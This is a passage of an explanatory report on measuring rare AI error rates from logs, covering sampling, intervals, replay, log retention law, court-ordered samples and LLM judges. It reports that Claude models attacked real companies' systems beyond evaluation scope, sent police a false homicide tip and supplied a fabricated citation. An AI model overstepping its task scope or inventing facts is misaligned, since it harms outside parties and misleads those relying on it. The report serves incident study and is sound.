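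This search is much stronger evidence than the July review, but it has gaps. About 472 million transcripts got no second reading, so the search could have missed an incident with no recognisable address in its transcript. It did find four known incidents again, but that is only a modest test of sensitivity because the searchers already knew what those incidents looked like. Anthropic did not say what share of all its transcripts the 481 million represent. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which should let it look for further gaps.

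What a search finds also depends on what the searchers are looking for. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide on 18 July. According to the police, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, nearly three weeks after announcing the result of its large search. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers unwanted form submissions and other lesser failures, which it rates as significantly less severe than the break-ins.

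The late discovery of the tip therefore doesn't contradict the September result. The transcript could have been outside the 481 million, or among them but below the search's severity threshold. Someone who reads "no further cases" needs to know what the company searched and what it counted as a case.

### Why six in 141,006 is not a general failure rate

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 0.004%, or one in 23,500. The outlet BTW Media warned that quoting such a percentage would create false precision, because the runs differed in model, test, configuration, date and opportunity. The differences in opportunity are the most serious, because they mean 141,006 is not the number of times the error could have happened.

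All the known incidents occurred in evaluations built by one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open. Without that access, the model had much less chance of reaching a real company. If only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs combined open internet access with a fictional target that the model could not reach, the error rate in those runs would be 0.6%, about 140 times the rate across all runs. Anthropic has not published the actual number of such runs.

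Adding the fourth incident brings the total to seven runs. Dividing that by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives a rate of about one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July figure. The rate fell because Anthropic had added many transcripts of tasks in which a break-in was probably never likely, not because the models were safer.

Simulations designed to provoke the behaviour produce far higher rates. When Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5, the model behind one of them, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Neither 80% nor 0.004% would be a sensible forecast for ordinary customers, because they seldom ask Claude to attack anything and their versions have safeguards that these tests left out.

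Four of the six runs in the numerator were repetitions of one evaluation and attacked the same target, so they provide less information than four unrelated failures would. The numerator also includes only the runs that the search found, and BTW Media noted that Anthropic had not published its complete search rules or an analysis of false alarms and missed cases. Six is best read as a minimum, and 141,006 as the size of the search.

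### Deletion and privacy

The logs often no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues found that, as of 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation needs more time. They suggest a longer default for riskier work, such as helping users with financial decisions.

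If summaries were deleted after 30 days, the hospital's investigators would have 30,000 of the 200,000 (15%), containing about 30 of the 200 errors. Stopping the deletion should be one of the first things they do, because each day of delay loses another 1,000 summaries, containing one error on average.

Keeping only the suspicious records for longer makes the error rate look too high. Suppose the hospital deletes ordinary summaries after 30 days but keeps every summary that drew a complaint. About 35 of the 41 caught cases would date from the earlier 170 days, so the log would contain 30,035 summaries, about 65 of them with errors. The apparent error rate would be 0.22%, more than twice the true rate. Investigators can avoid this by leaving out any entry that was kept only because someone had reported it.

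Hospitals have good reasons to delete medical records that nobody needs, and privacy law may require it. But a pharmacist counting wrong doses needs the drug, the order, the summary and the time, and seldom the patient's name. The hospital can replace names with codes and store the key separately, so staff can still find and warn the patients affected. If it has to delete the text, it can keep daily totals for each software version, which preserve the denominator of the error rate, and perhaps a small random sample of full entries. A court can also order a company to keep logs past their scheduled deletion or hand over a sample of them.

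### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets minimum rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring or credit decisions and some medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. A vendor could probably comply without keeping every raw output.

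Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the automatically generated logs they control. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, sets a different period.

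Six months is a short time to keep logs when errors go unnoticed. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant makes one error a day for nine months, about 274 errors, and the hospital deletes each log entry after six months. If a patient is harmed on the last day and staff stop the deletion at once, the log still holds about 183 of the errors. If staff fix the fault that day but take two months to stop the deletion, only about 122 errors remain, all from the last four months of the faulty period.

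The surviving log would also begin after the error had started, so the investigators could not date its onset or compare it with the period before. They could not tell from the log alone whether the errors had lasted nine months or two years. Longer storage mattered in a real case, Anthropic's fourth incident. If the company had deleted transcripts after six months, the one from January would have been gone by the end of July, before staff found the missing set.

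Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died. The provider must also investigate, but before informing the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This helps preserve the faulty version, although the article does not expressly require anyone to stop deleting logs. For AI that is itself a medical device, the reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because separate device rules govern injuries.

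Most of these duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 73 is in a part of the Act that generally applies from 2 August 2026, but it concerns high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the rules defining those systems apply.

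### Replaying stored inputs

If the outputs have gone but the inputs survive, investigators can replay them, which means running the stored inputs again on the same model version. They should run each one many times. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same order could produce the right dose on one run and the wrong dose on the next. For each input:

estimated chance of an error = wrong outputs ÷ number of replays

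Adding these chances across all the inputs gives the expected number of errors among the lost outputs. Suppose the hospital had lost 10,000 summaries and replayed each input 20 times. If readers found 200 errors in the 200,000 new summaries, the expected number among the lost ones would be 200 ÷ 20, or ten.

What the hospital can do next depends on how those 200 errors are spread across the inputs. If ten inputs produced errors on all 20 replays, the original summaries were almost certainly wrong too, and staff know which patients to contact. If 200 inputs produced one error each, the best estimate is still ten errors in the original summaries, but the true number could easily be anywhere from 4 to 17, and nobody can tell which patients' summaries contained them.

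Replay can also show that a logged run was unusual. In one of the July incidents, an internal Anthropic research model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points within the stored transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs. Anthropic concluded that the original stop may have been luck. An investigator with only the log could have mistaken the stop for the model's usual behaviour.

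A replay that loses or moves a single line of the original input could produce a very different error rate. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its input, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Replaying a stored request may also fail to reproduce an error if the conditions around the model are different. The vendor may have retired the version that made the errors, or changed its temperature or standing instructions. If the assistant looks up a patient's record that now contains the corrected dose, the replayed summary will be right even though the original was wrong. Replay would also have missed the routing fault that affected Claude in 2025 if engineers had sent the stored requests to correctly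 configured servers. For these reasons, Ezell and colleagues want developers to preserve settings and records of changes, and to give investigators secure access to the same version and running environment when an incident is severe enough.

Agent runs are harder to replay because nobody should repeat a real purchase or break-in to see how often it happens. For longer replays, Anthropic had a Claude model simulate the tools' responses, but warned that these could not perfectly reproduce the original environment. Its replays also started partway through a run, so some of the bad behaviour may have continued what was already in the transcript.

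Investigators can test a replay on a stretch of log in which both inputs and outputs survive. Suppose 30,000 surviving summaries contain 30 errors. If replaying their inputs 20 times each yields about 600 errors, the replay reproduces the original rate, at least for that stretch. If it yields only 120, the replay is missing some condition that helped cause the errors, and investigators should not use it to fill gaps elsewhere in the log.

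## Estimating a rare error rate from a random sample

The hospital's log contains all 200,000 summaries and the orders behind them, so investigators could in principle count every wrong dose. At two minutes a summary, that would take one pharmacist about 6,700 hours, while reading a sample of 3,000 would take 100 hours. If a computer picks the sample at random, with every summary equally likely to be chosen, the share of sampled summaries with errors will on average equal the share in the whole log.

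Adding the 41 caught cases to this sample would inflate the estimated error rate, as would retaining summaries for longer if they drew complaints. A caught case counts only if the computer randomly selects it for the sample.

### Two errors in 3,000 summaries

Suppose the pharmacists find two wrong doses. The estimated error rate is 2 ÷ 3,000, or 0.067%, which implies about 133 errors in the log. The true number is 200, but a properly drawn sample can easily produce an estimate this low. At the true rate, a sample of 3,000 contains three errors on average, and 42% of such samples contain two or fewer.

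The binomial formula gives the chance of each possible count:

chance of exactly k errors = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here n is the number of summaries read, p is the error rate, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k summaries out of n. The formula treats each summary as an independent draw, which is close enough when the sample is a small part of the log.

Like the earlier interval for a single harm, the Clopper–Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, allows a 2.5% chance at each end, but it uses this formula to calculate the chances. For two errors in 3,000, the interval runs from about 0.008% to 0.24%, or 16 to about 480 errors in the log.

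The departments' records already prove that there were at least 41 errors, so the lower end doesn't help these investigators. The upper end is new information, because the sample makes a total of several thousand errors very unlikely, and the investigators could not have ruled that out from the caught cases alone.

Many textbooks and spreadsheets use a simpler interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). With two errors in 3,000, it runs from −0.03% to 0.16%. A negative error rate is impossible, and the upper end is too low, corresponding to about 320 errors instead of 480. The simpler interval works well only when the sample contains a few dozen errors or more.

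### A sample with no errors

If the pharmacists had found no errors at all, the estimate would have been zero, but the true rate could still be well above it. The chance of finding none in n summaries is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

95% upper limit when no errors are found ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 3,000 summaries the limit is 0.1%, or 200 errors in the log, which is also the true number. About one in twenty samples of this size would contain no errors, and a hospital that drew one of these might announce that its assistant was safe.

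The rule of three puts the whole 5% risk of being wrong at the upper limit, since the rate can't be below zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval allows only 2.5% there, so its upper limit is higher, at about 3.7 ÷ n, or 246 errors. Investigators should state which limit they use.

The manager who checked 1,000 summaries on the morning after the harm and found no errors could have ruled out only error rates above 0.3%, which is 600 errors over the 200 days. Even that conclusion assumes the day was typical, an assumption that a random sample from the whole log doesn't need.

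### Precision depends on the errors found

The count of a rare event typically varies by about its own square root. If a sample contains k errors, the margin on either side of the estimate, as a fraction of the estimate, is therefore:

relative margin ≈ 1.96 ÷ √k

With 16 errors, the margin is 49% of the estimated rate, and with 100 it is about 20%. Halving the margin takes four times as many errors, so about four times as much reading. Reading more outputs narrows the margin only by finding more errors, so a million outputs containing four errors give a less precise estimate, relative to the rate, than 2,000 outputs containing 40.

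For a margin of 25%, the hospital's investigators would need about 61 errors. At 0.1%, that means reading about 61,000 summaries. Because this is a large part of the log, they can apply a finite-population correction, which allows for the fact that each summary read leaves fewer unread:

corrected sample = n ÷ (1 + n ÷ N)

N is the number of summaries in the log. The correction reduces the sample to about 47,000, which would still take a pharmacist nearly 1,600 hours to review. When the sample is a tiny fraction of the log, the correction makes almost no difference, so a sample of 3,000 is nearly as informative about 200 million summaries as about 200,000.

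### Choosing a sample size in court

In October 2023, Concord Music Group and other music publishers sued Anthropic, alleging that it had trained Claude on their song lyrics and that Claude's answers infringed their copyright. In March 2025, the court ordered Anthropic to hand over a "statistically significant" sample of users' prompts and Claude's outputs from September 2023 to March 2024. The parties wanted to measure how often users asked for lyrics. These requests were not errors, but the task was similar because they were rare and the log was too large to read.

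Chen (2025), in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, put the log at "hundreds of millions" of records. Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, used the standard sample-size formula for very large datasets:

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (p × E²)

Here p is the expected share of records that contain the event, and E is the relative margin. For a rare event, the formula is the 1.96 ÷ √k rule rearranged, because k, the number of such records in the sample, should be about n × p. Both sides accepted a confidence level of 95% and a p of 0.006%, or six records in 100,000, but they disagreed about E.

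| Relative margin | Records needed | Lyrics requests expected | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.02 million | 61 | Anthropic |
| 11.3% | 5.0 million | 301 | The court |
| 5% | 25.6 million | 1,537 | The publishers |

The publishers' own figure was 24.5 million. The finite-population correction would explain the difference if the log held about 570 million records, which fits Chen's description. That total is only an inference from the arithmetic, and the court let Anthropic keep its detailed query counts confidential.

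In Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers objected to using a single rate of 0.006% for many kinds of prompts and outputs. The objection was strong because if one kind were ten times rarer, a sample of 1 million would contain only about six examples, too few for a useful estimate, while a sample of 24.5 million would contain about 147.

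They also argued that 1 million records were too few to capture rare but important events, such as Anthropic's founder using Claude to search for their lyrics. This is a weak argument for a larger random sample, because if the log held 570 million records, even a sample of 24.5 million would have only about a 4% chance of including any particular one. A targeted search is a better way to find a known event.

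Anthropic replied that statisticians widely accept a 25% margin for very rare events, and that the extra precision would not justify the cost of reviewing more records. It also accused the publishers of inconsistency, because their complaint alleged that "literally millions" of records contained the word "lyric", yet they now compared lyrics requests to lightning strikes. On the overall rate, Anthropic had the stronger argument. If one in 1,000 records contained a lyrics request, its sample would contain about 1,000 of them and give a margin of about 6%.

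Chen also objected to the publishers' plan to take records from a fixed set of calendar days before and after the complaint. Claude's user base was growing quickly, people use it differently at weekends, and the publishers' own investigators may have been testing it around the time they sued. Such a sample could misrepresent the other months, however many records it contained.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) set the sample at 5 million randomly chosen records, with a margin of error of about 11.3%. At the hearing, the publishers' expert had accepted margins from 5% to 25%, and Chen had accepted 10% to 50%. The court chose a margin within both ranges after weighing the burden on Anthropic against the needs of the case.

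The court also struck the paragraph in which Chen defended the 25% margin, because one of its citations named an article that did not exist. Dukanovic (2025) explained in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* that Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format the citation and that Claude had supplied a false title and authors. The real article, by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke, recommends margins of 10% to 50% for rare events. Wider margins make the estimate imprecise and the interval unreliable, while narrower ones can require impractically large samples.

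The formula requires the rate that the sample is supposed to measure. If the true share of lyrics requests were 0.0006%, the 5 million records would contain about 30 of them and the margin would be 36%. A small pilot sample can provide a rough estimate of the rate. The hospital's investigators could treat their first 3,000 summaries as a pilot and use the result to decide how many more to read, allowing for the wide range of rates consistent with two errors.

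### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other news organisations suing OpenAI over copyright in New York originally demanded 1.4 billion user conversations, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). The dispute later centred on a random sample of 20 million consumer ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI retains tens of billions of such logs.

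OpenAI (2025) told the court in a letter that the plaintiffs' expert had expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of outputs to contain relevant information. In 20 million conversations, that would be 200 to 1,200 relevant ones, with a relative margin of error of about 14% at the lower rate and 6% at the higher. The sample was large enough, by the standard of the *Concord* order, to estimate an overall rate.

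The Decoder reported, however, that the Times rejected the limit of 20 million conversations because it wanted to show systematic violations and trends over time. An expert for OpenAI, the computer scientist Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, called the sample statistically valid. Both positions are reasonable, because a sample can be large enough to estimate an overall rate but too small to show monthly trends. Two hundred relevant conversations over 24 months is about eight a month, which gives each monthly rate a margin of error of roughly 70%. Even 1,200 would give a monthly margin of about 28%.

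Reusing a sample size from another case is risky for the same reason. A protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, one of the related New York cases, used the parameters from *Concord*, which gave two samples of 5 million rows each. At the lower rate of 0.001%, each sample would contain only about 50 relevant rows, and the margin of error would be 28% instead of 11.3%.

The definition of a relevant conversation affected the required sample size more than any choice of margin did. The plaintiffs later argued that 14% to 24% of conversations were relevant, citing research that had classified that share as "Seeking Information". OpenAI answered that asking how to poach an egg has no bearing on a newspaper's copyright. If 14% of conversations had been relevant, a sample of about 1,850 would have been enough for the margin in *Concord*.

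OpenAI proposed searching the 20 million chat logs first, for example for runs of words that matched news articles, and handing over only the results. It argued that removing names and passwords would still leave private material such as medical details and confidential source code. The objection was serious, but a plaintiff who received only the results could not check what the search had missed. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that on 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders requiring OpenAI to produce the whole sample.

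A sample can support conclusions only about the records it came from. This sample excluded business customers and developers who use OpenAI's models through its API, so it cannot show how often the outputs they received copied an article.

In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs in addition to the 20 million in the sample, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). All 88 million came from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. In July, News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had forced them to accept the 20 million sample by misdescribing its searchable logs.

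### Reading more from some groups than from others

If the plaintiffs pooled the 88 million logs with the random sample, outputs from before the filter would make up at least four-fifths of the total, whatever their share of real use. The *Concord* order created a similar imbalance by calling for 2.5 million records from the 27 days up to the lawsuit and 2.5 million from the 156 days after it. The earlier period covers about 15% of the days but supplies half of the sample.

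Dividing a log into groups and sampling each separately is called stratified sampling, and the groups are strata. To estimate the total, investigators have to weight each stratum by its real size:

estimated errors = sum over the strata of (outputs in the stratum × errors found ÷ outputs read)

Suppose that 0.012% of users' requests to Claude were for lyrics before the lawsuit, and 0.004% after it. The pooled *Concord* sample would show 0.008%. If traffic was the same every day, weighting each period by its share of traffic would give the correct figure, about 0.005%. But weighting makes the estimate less precise. With even traffic and the same rate in both periods, the margin of error for the whole period would be about 14%, because the later period has 85% of the traffic but only half of the records. The equal split does give the parties a usable estimate for each period.

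The hospital's investigators might read a larger share of the summaries that list high-risk drugs such as insulin and methotrexate. Suppose 20,000 summaries list such a drug and contain 120 of the 200 errors, while the other 180,000 contain 80. The pharmacists read 1,500 from each group and find nine errors in the high-risk group and one in the other. The weighted estimate is 20,000 × 9 ÷ 1,500 + 180,000 × 1 ÷ 1,500, or 240 errors. Without weights, the estimate would be 200,000 × 10 ÷ 3,000, or about 667.

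This design most improves the estimate for the high-risk group. A simple random sample of 3,000 would contain, on average, only 300 high-risk summaries and fewer than two of their errors. The estimate for the whole log improves only slightly, with its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies from sample to sample, falling from about 115 errors to 106. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the larger group, where each error found adds 120 to the estimated total. Investigators can also stratify by whether an automated reader flagged the output.

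### Errors that come in clusters

Summaries also give less information when they tend to go wrong together. Suppose the hospital has 2,000 clinicians, and its record system makes it much easier to retrieve files one clinician at a time. The investigators pick 300 clinicians at random and read 10 summaries from each. If one doctor writes orders in a way the assistant misreads, several of that doctor's 10 summaries may be wrong for the same reason.

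The loss of information depends on the correlation between summaries from the same clinician. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any other two summaries, and 1 if a clinician's summaries are either all right or all wrong. Survey researchers express the loss as a design effect. AmeriSpeak, an American survey panel, defines this as the variance under the design actually used divided by the variance under simple random sampling with the same sample size. For groups of equal size, it is approximately:

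design effect = 1 + (summaries per clinician − 1) × correlation

With 10 summaries per clinician and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 3,000 summaries are equivalent to about 3,000 ÷ 1.9, or 1,580, independent ones. If the pharmacists found no errors, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 380 errors in the log instead of 200. If they instead read 50 summaries from each of 60 clinicians, the 3,000 summaries would be equivalent to only about 510 independent ones.

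A correlation of 0.1 is strong for a rare error. At an error rate of 0.1%, it means that if one of a clinician's summaries is wrong, the chance that another is wrong is about 10%, a hundred times the average. Two errors are far too few to estimate the correlation, so the investigators would have to try several plausible values and report how the interval changes.

They can avoid the problem by drawing individual summaries at random from the whole log. The ordinary interval then works for the error rate in that log, however the errors cluster. Clustering still matters if someone uses the result to predict the error rate at another hospital, because the log reflects the habits of only 2,000 clinicians. It also matters for counting the people affected, as with the misrouted Claude requests, where the same rate per request could mean that many users were affected or only a few.

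AAPOR's *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), a standard from the American association of public opinion researchers, calls for survey reports to give the sampling error and discuss whether it has been adjusted for the design effect. The same rule would suit published error rates, because a reader who knows only that investigators checked 3,000 outputs can't tell whether the estimate is as precise as one from 3,000 independently drawn outputs or from 510.

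### When direct counting finds nothing

Even a large sample may contain no instances of a very rare error. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates the rate of such errors by making them more common and then calculating back to the original rate. The method applies to a model that someone can still run, so it estimates the chance of an error in new outputs rather than counting errors in an old log.

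In the researchers' main example, a model completes a line of code that compares two secret tokens, such as passwords. An ordinary equality test counts as a failure because its running time can leak information about the secret. The researchers took Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, and trained it further to write a safe comparison. A sample of 2,000 outputs from either version typically contained no failures. By the rule of three, that puts each failure rate below about 0.15%, but it doesn't show whether the training helped. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand outputs to show by direct counting that it did.

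The method begins by amplifying the failure. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, here meaning a word or part of a word. The safety training changed those probabilities, and the researchers reverse the change and exaggerate it:

log p(α) = log p(original) + α × [log p(original) − log p(trained)] + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and 0 gives the original. As α rises above 0, the model moves further from its safety training, and failures become frequent enough to count.

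The next step is to choose α. If it is too low, there are few failures to count, and if it is too high, nearly every output fails and the failure rate levels off. The researchers look for a range in between where the logarithm of the failure rate rises in a roughly straight line. They find it by measuring how far the amplified model's probabilities have moved from the original's, which doesn't require anyone to judge the outputs. In the example, they chose α = 4.5.

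They then judge 1,024 outputs at that setting. In the example, 124 of them, or 12%, were failures. The token probabilities of those failures also show how steeply the failure rate changes with α. This slope lets the researchers follow the line back to the models they care about:

estimated rate at β = rate at α × e^(slope × (β − α))

Here β is 0 for the original model and −1 for the trained one. If the slope were 1.5, the 12% would correspond to about 0.014% for the original model and 0.003% for the trained one. A slope 10% steeper would cut the trained model's estimate by more than half, so a small error in the slope can cause a large error in the estimated rate.

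Reichherzer and colleagues compared the method with direct counts in 41 cases, some with failure rates below 0.01%. The estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 of them, and the typical miss was a factor of about 1.4. Among the worst misses, one estimate was about an eighth of the directly measured rate and another was five times too high.

Part of the disagreement may be due to chance, because the direct counts are also uncertain. Each contained at least five failures, but a count of five has a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 11.7. Requiring five failures also limited the comparison to rates that direct counting could still measure, so the method remains untested at lower rates, where it would be most useful.

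As a cross-check, the researchers also reweight the same failures by how likely the target model would be to write each one. This importance-sampling estimate doesn't depend on the straight line, but it can badly underestimate the rate if the amplified model rarely writes the kinds of failure that the target model produces. In one coding task, the amplified failures included none of the failing programs found by direct counting. The reweighted estimate was about 1% of the directly measured rate, while the straight-line estimate was 131% of it.

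The main estimate assumes that the line stays straight from the amplified setting to the target, but the researchers can measure its slope only at the amplified end. The method also requires full token probabilities from two related versions of the model, and the training that separates them must have changed how often the failure occurs. The evidence so far comes from one base model writing short pieces of code in response to fixed prompts.

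The hospital would need its vendor's help to use the method, because it would not normally have access to either version's token probabilities. If the vendor had trained the assistant to avoid wrong doses and kept the version from before that training, the vendor could estimate the chance of a wrong dose for particular stored inputs, including some that produced no errors in 20 replays. The hospital would still need a representative set of inputs to turn those chances into an error rate for the 200 days.

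## Searching all the logs with an automated reader

After finding two errors in 3,000 summaries, the hospital's pharmacists could say only that the log held between 16 and about 480 errors, and reading the rest would take them thousands of hours. An automated reader, a program that labels each logged output as an error or not, can cover the whole log much faster. The program is often a language model, called an LLM judge when used this way. At the hospital, it would check whether the doses in each summary match the patient's discharge order. It also makes mistakes, and when real errors are rare, its false alarms can easily outnumber them.

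### Sensitivity and specificity

Suppose the hospital's reader has a sensitivity of 75%, so it flags 150 of the 200 wrong summaries. Its specificity is 99.5%, so it wrongly flags 0.5% of the 199,800 correct ones, or about 1,000.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Correct | about 1,000 | about 198,800 | 199,800 |
| Total | about 1,150 | about 198,850 | 200,000 |

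This reader labels about 99.5% of summaries correctly, but only 13% of its flags are real errors. Reporting all 1,150 flags as errors would overstate the number of errors almost sixfold. When errors are rare, overall accuracy is as misleading as raw agreement between two pharmacists.

The raw number of flags can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the error rate at which false alarms and missed errors cancel out. For the hospital's reader, that rate is about 2%, so the number of flags is too high when the true error rate is below 2% and too low when it is above.

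### Correcting the number of flags

The investigators can see only the bottom row of the table. If they know the reader's sensitivity and specificity, they can work backwards from it, because every flag is either a real error or a false alarm:

flagged share = error rate × sensitivity + (1 − error rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the error rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

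error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The hospital's flagged share is 1,150 ÷ 200,000, or 0.575%. The correction gives an error rate of (0.00575 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.75 + 0.995 − 1), which is 0.1007%, or about 201 errors. This matches the true number apart from rounding.

The investigators need to know the specificity almost exactly, because an error of a tenth of a percentage point would greatly change the total they estimate from the same 1,150 flags.

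| Assumed specificity | Estimated errors in the log |
|---|---|
| 99.6% | about 470 |
| 99.5% | about 201 |
| 99.45% | about 67 |
| 99.4% | about −67 |

The correction subtracts the expected false alarms, 0.5% of the log, from the observed flags, 0.575%. The difference is so small that a slight mistake in the 0.5% can change the estimate greatly. A mistake in the sensitivity changes it much less. Assuming a sensitivity of 60% gives an estimate of 252 errors, and assuming 90% gives 168.

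Measuring specificity requires a calibration set, a collection of outputs that both people and the reader have labelled. Suppose the hospital's set includes 3,000 correct summaries and the reader wrongly flags 15 of them. The exact interval for its false-alarm rate runs from 0.28% to 0.82%. A rate of 0.28% would imply about 790 errors in the log, while 0.82% would give an estimate well below zero. To narrow the margin to 50 errors either way, the pharmacists would need about 550,000 correct summaries, nearly three times as many as the log contains.

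Lee and colleagues propose an interval that includes this uncertainty. It rests on the following approximate variance, the square of the estimate's typical error:

variance = [F(1 − F) ÷ n + (1 − p)² × c(1 − c) ÷ m₀ + p² × s(1 − s) ÷ m₁] ÷ (s + c − 1)²

Here F is the flagged share, n the number of outputs the reader labelled, p the error rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The calibration set contains m₀ correct outputs and m₁ errors. The middle term comes from uncertainty in the specificity. With 3,000 correct summaries and 40 wrong ones, it makes up about 98% of the hospital's variance, so more computing time or more examples of known errors would not help.

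Lee and colleagues also give a condition under which a corrected reader estimates the error rate more precisely than people who read the same number of outputs and count the errors. They assume that the reader can label an unlimited number of outputs. If the reader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the condition implies that both must be at least about 99.9% when the error rate is 0.1%. None of the seven models they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

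### Reading the flags and sampling the rest

The hospital can avoid relying on the specificity by having pharmacists read every flagged summary. At two minutes each, the 1,150 flagged summaries take 38 hours to read. The pharmacists discard the false alarms and confirm 150 wrong doses. The true total is at least 150, because a pharmacist has checked each of these errors.

They then have to find out what the reader missed, so they read a random sample of the unflagged summaries:

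estimated errors = errors among the flagged + unflagged outputs × (errors in the sample ÷ outputs in the sample)

Suppose they read 4,000 of the 198,850 unflagged summaries and find one wrong dose. That implies about 50 missed errors (198,850 ÷ 4,000), for a total of about 200. The exact interval for one error in 4,000 corresponds to about 1 to 277 missed errors, which puts the total between about 151 and 427.

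The pharmacists were slightly lucky that their estimate matched the true number. A sample of this size would contain no errors 37% of the time, which would make the estimate 150. It would contain two or more 27% of the time, which would make the estimate 249 or higher. The estimate is typically off by about 50 errors, compared with about 87 if the pharmacists had read 5,150 summaries chosen at random from the whole log. A simple random sample would need about 15,000 summaries to be as accurate.

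Most of the improvement is at the lower end of the range. A random sample of 5,150 summaries with five errors would give an interval of about 63 to 453, so the upper limit barely changes. Only a larger sample of the unflagged summaries would lower it. With 16,000 summaries and four errors, the range for the total would narrow to about 164 to 277, but this would take more than 500 hours.

Lawyers use the same check and call it an elusion test. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails for the relevant ones and hand them over. Software sorts the emails, and reviewers then check a random sample of those it set aside as irrelevant. The share of relevant emails in that sample is the elusion rate, an estimate of how much the search missed.

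An elusion rate can make an automated reader look much better than it is. The hospital's rate is 1 in 4,000, or 0.025%, although its reader missed a quarter of the errors. The pharmacists' own results would put the reader's sensitivity anywhere from 35% (150 of 427) to 99% (150 of 151). Even a reader that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of only 0.1%, the error rate of the whole log. Anyone who receives an elusion rate should therefore also ask how many errors were found among the flags.

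A random sample of the transcripts that Anthropic's first scan passed over would likewise have shown how much that scan could have missed.

The pharmacists' own mistakes can also distort the total, since each error in the unflagged sample stands for about 50 in the log. A pharmacist who wrongly marked one in every 1,000 correct summaries as an error would add about four false errors to the sample and 200 to the estimate. A second pharmacist should therefore check every error found in the unflagged sample. Shuffling the flagged and unflagged summaries together and hiding the flags also helps, as it does with control cases.

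Many automated readers can give a score instead of a yes or no, and the pharmacists can use it to decide where to look. Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged summaries scored just below the threshold and contain 40 of the 50 missed errors. If the pharmacists read 2,000 of these and 2,000 of the others, and weight each group by its size, their estimate will typically be off by about 33 errors instead of about 50. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lower-scoring group, where finding a single error would add 94 to the estimated total.

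Investigators should fix the sample size before they start, because the ordinary confidence interval is not valid if they stop reading as soon as the result looks reassuring. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs an upper limit that remains valid whenever the tester stops, even if an imperfect model supplies some of the labels. That limit applies to the chance of meeting a new type of failure, so the hospital couldn't use it directly to count wrong doses.

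### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, needs neither the sensitivity nor the specificity. People read a random sample of the log, ignoring the flags, and measure how far the reader's count exceeds the real one. They then subtract that excess from the reader's result for the whole log:

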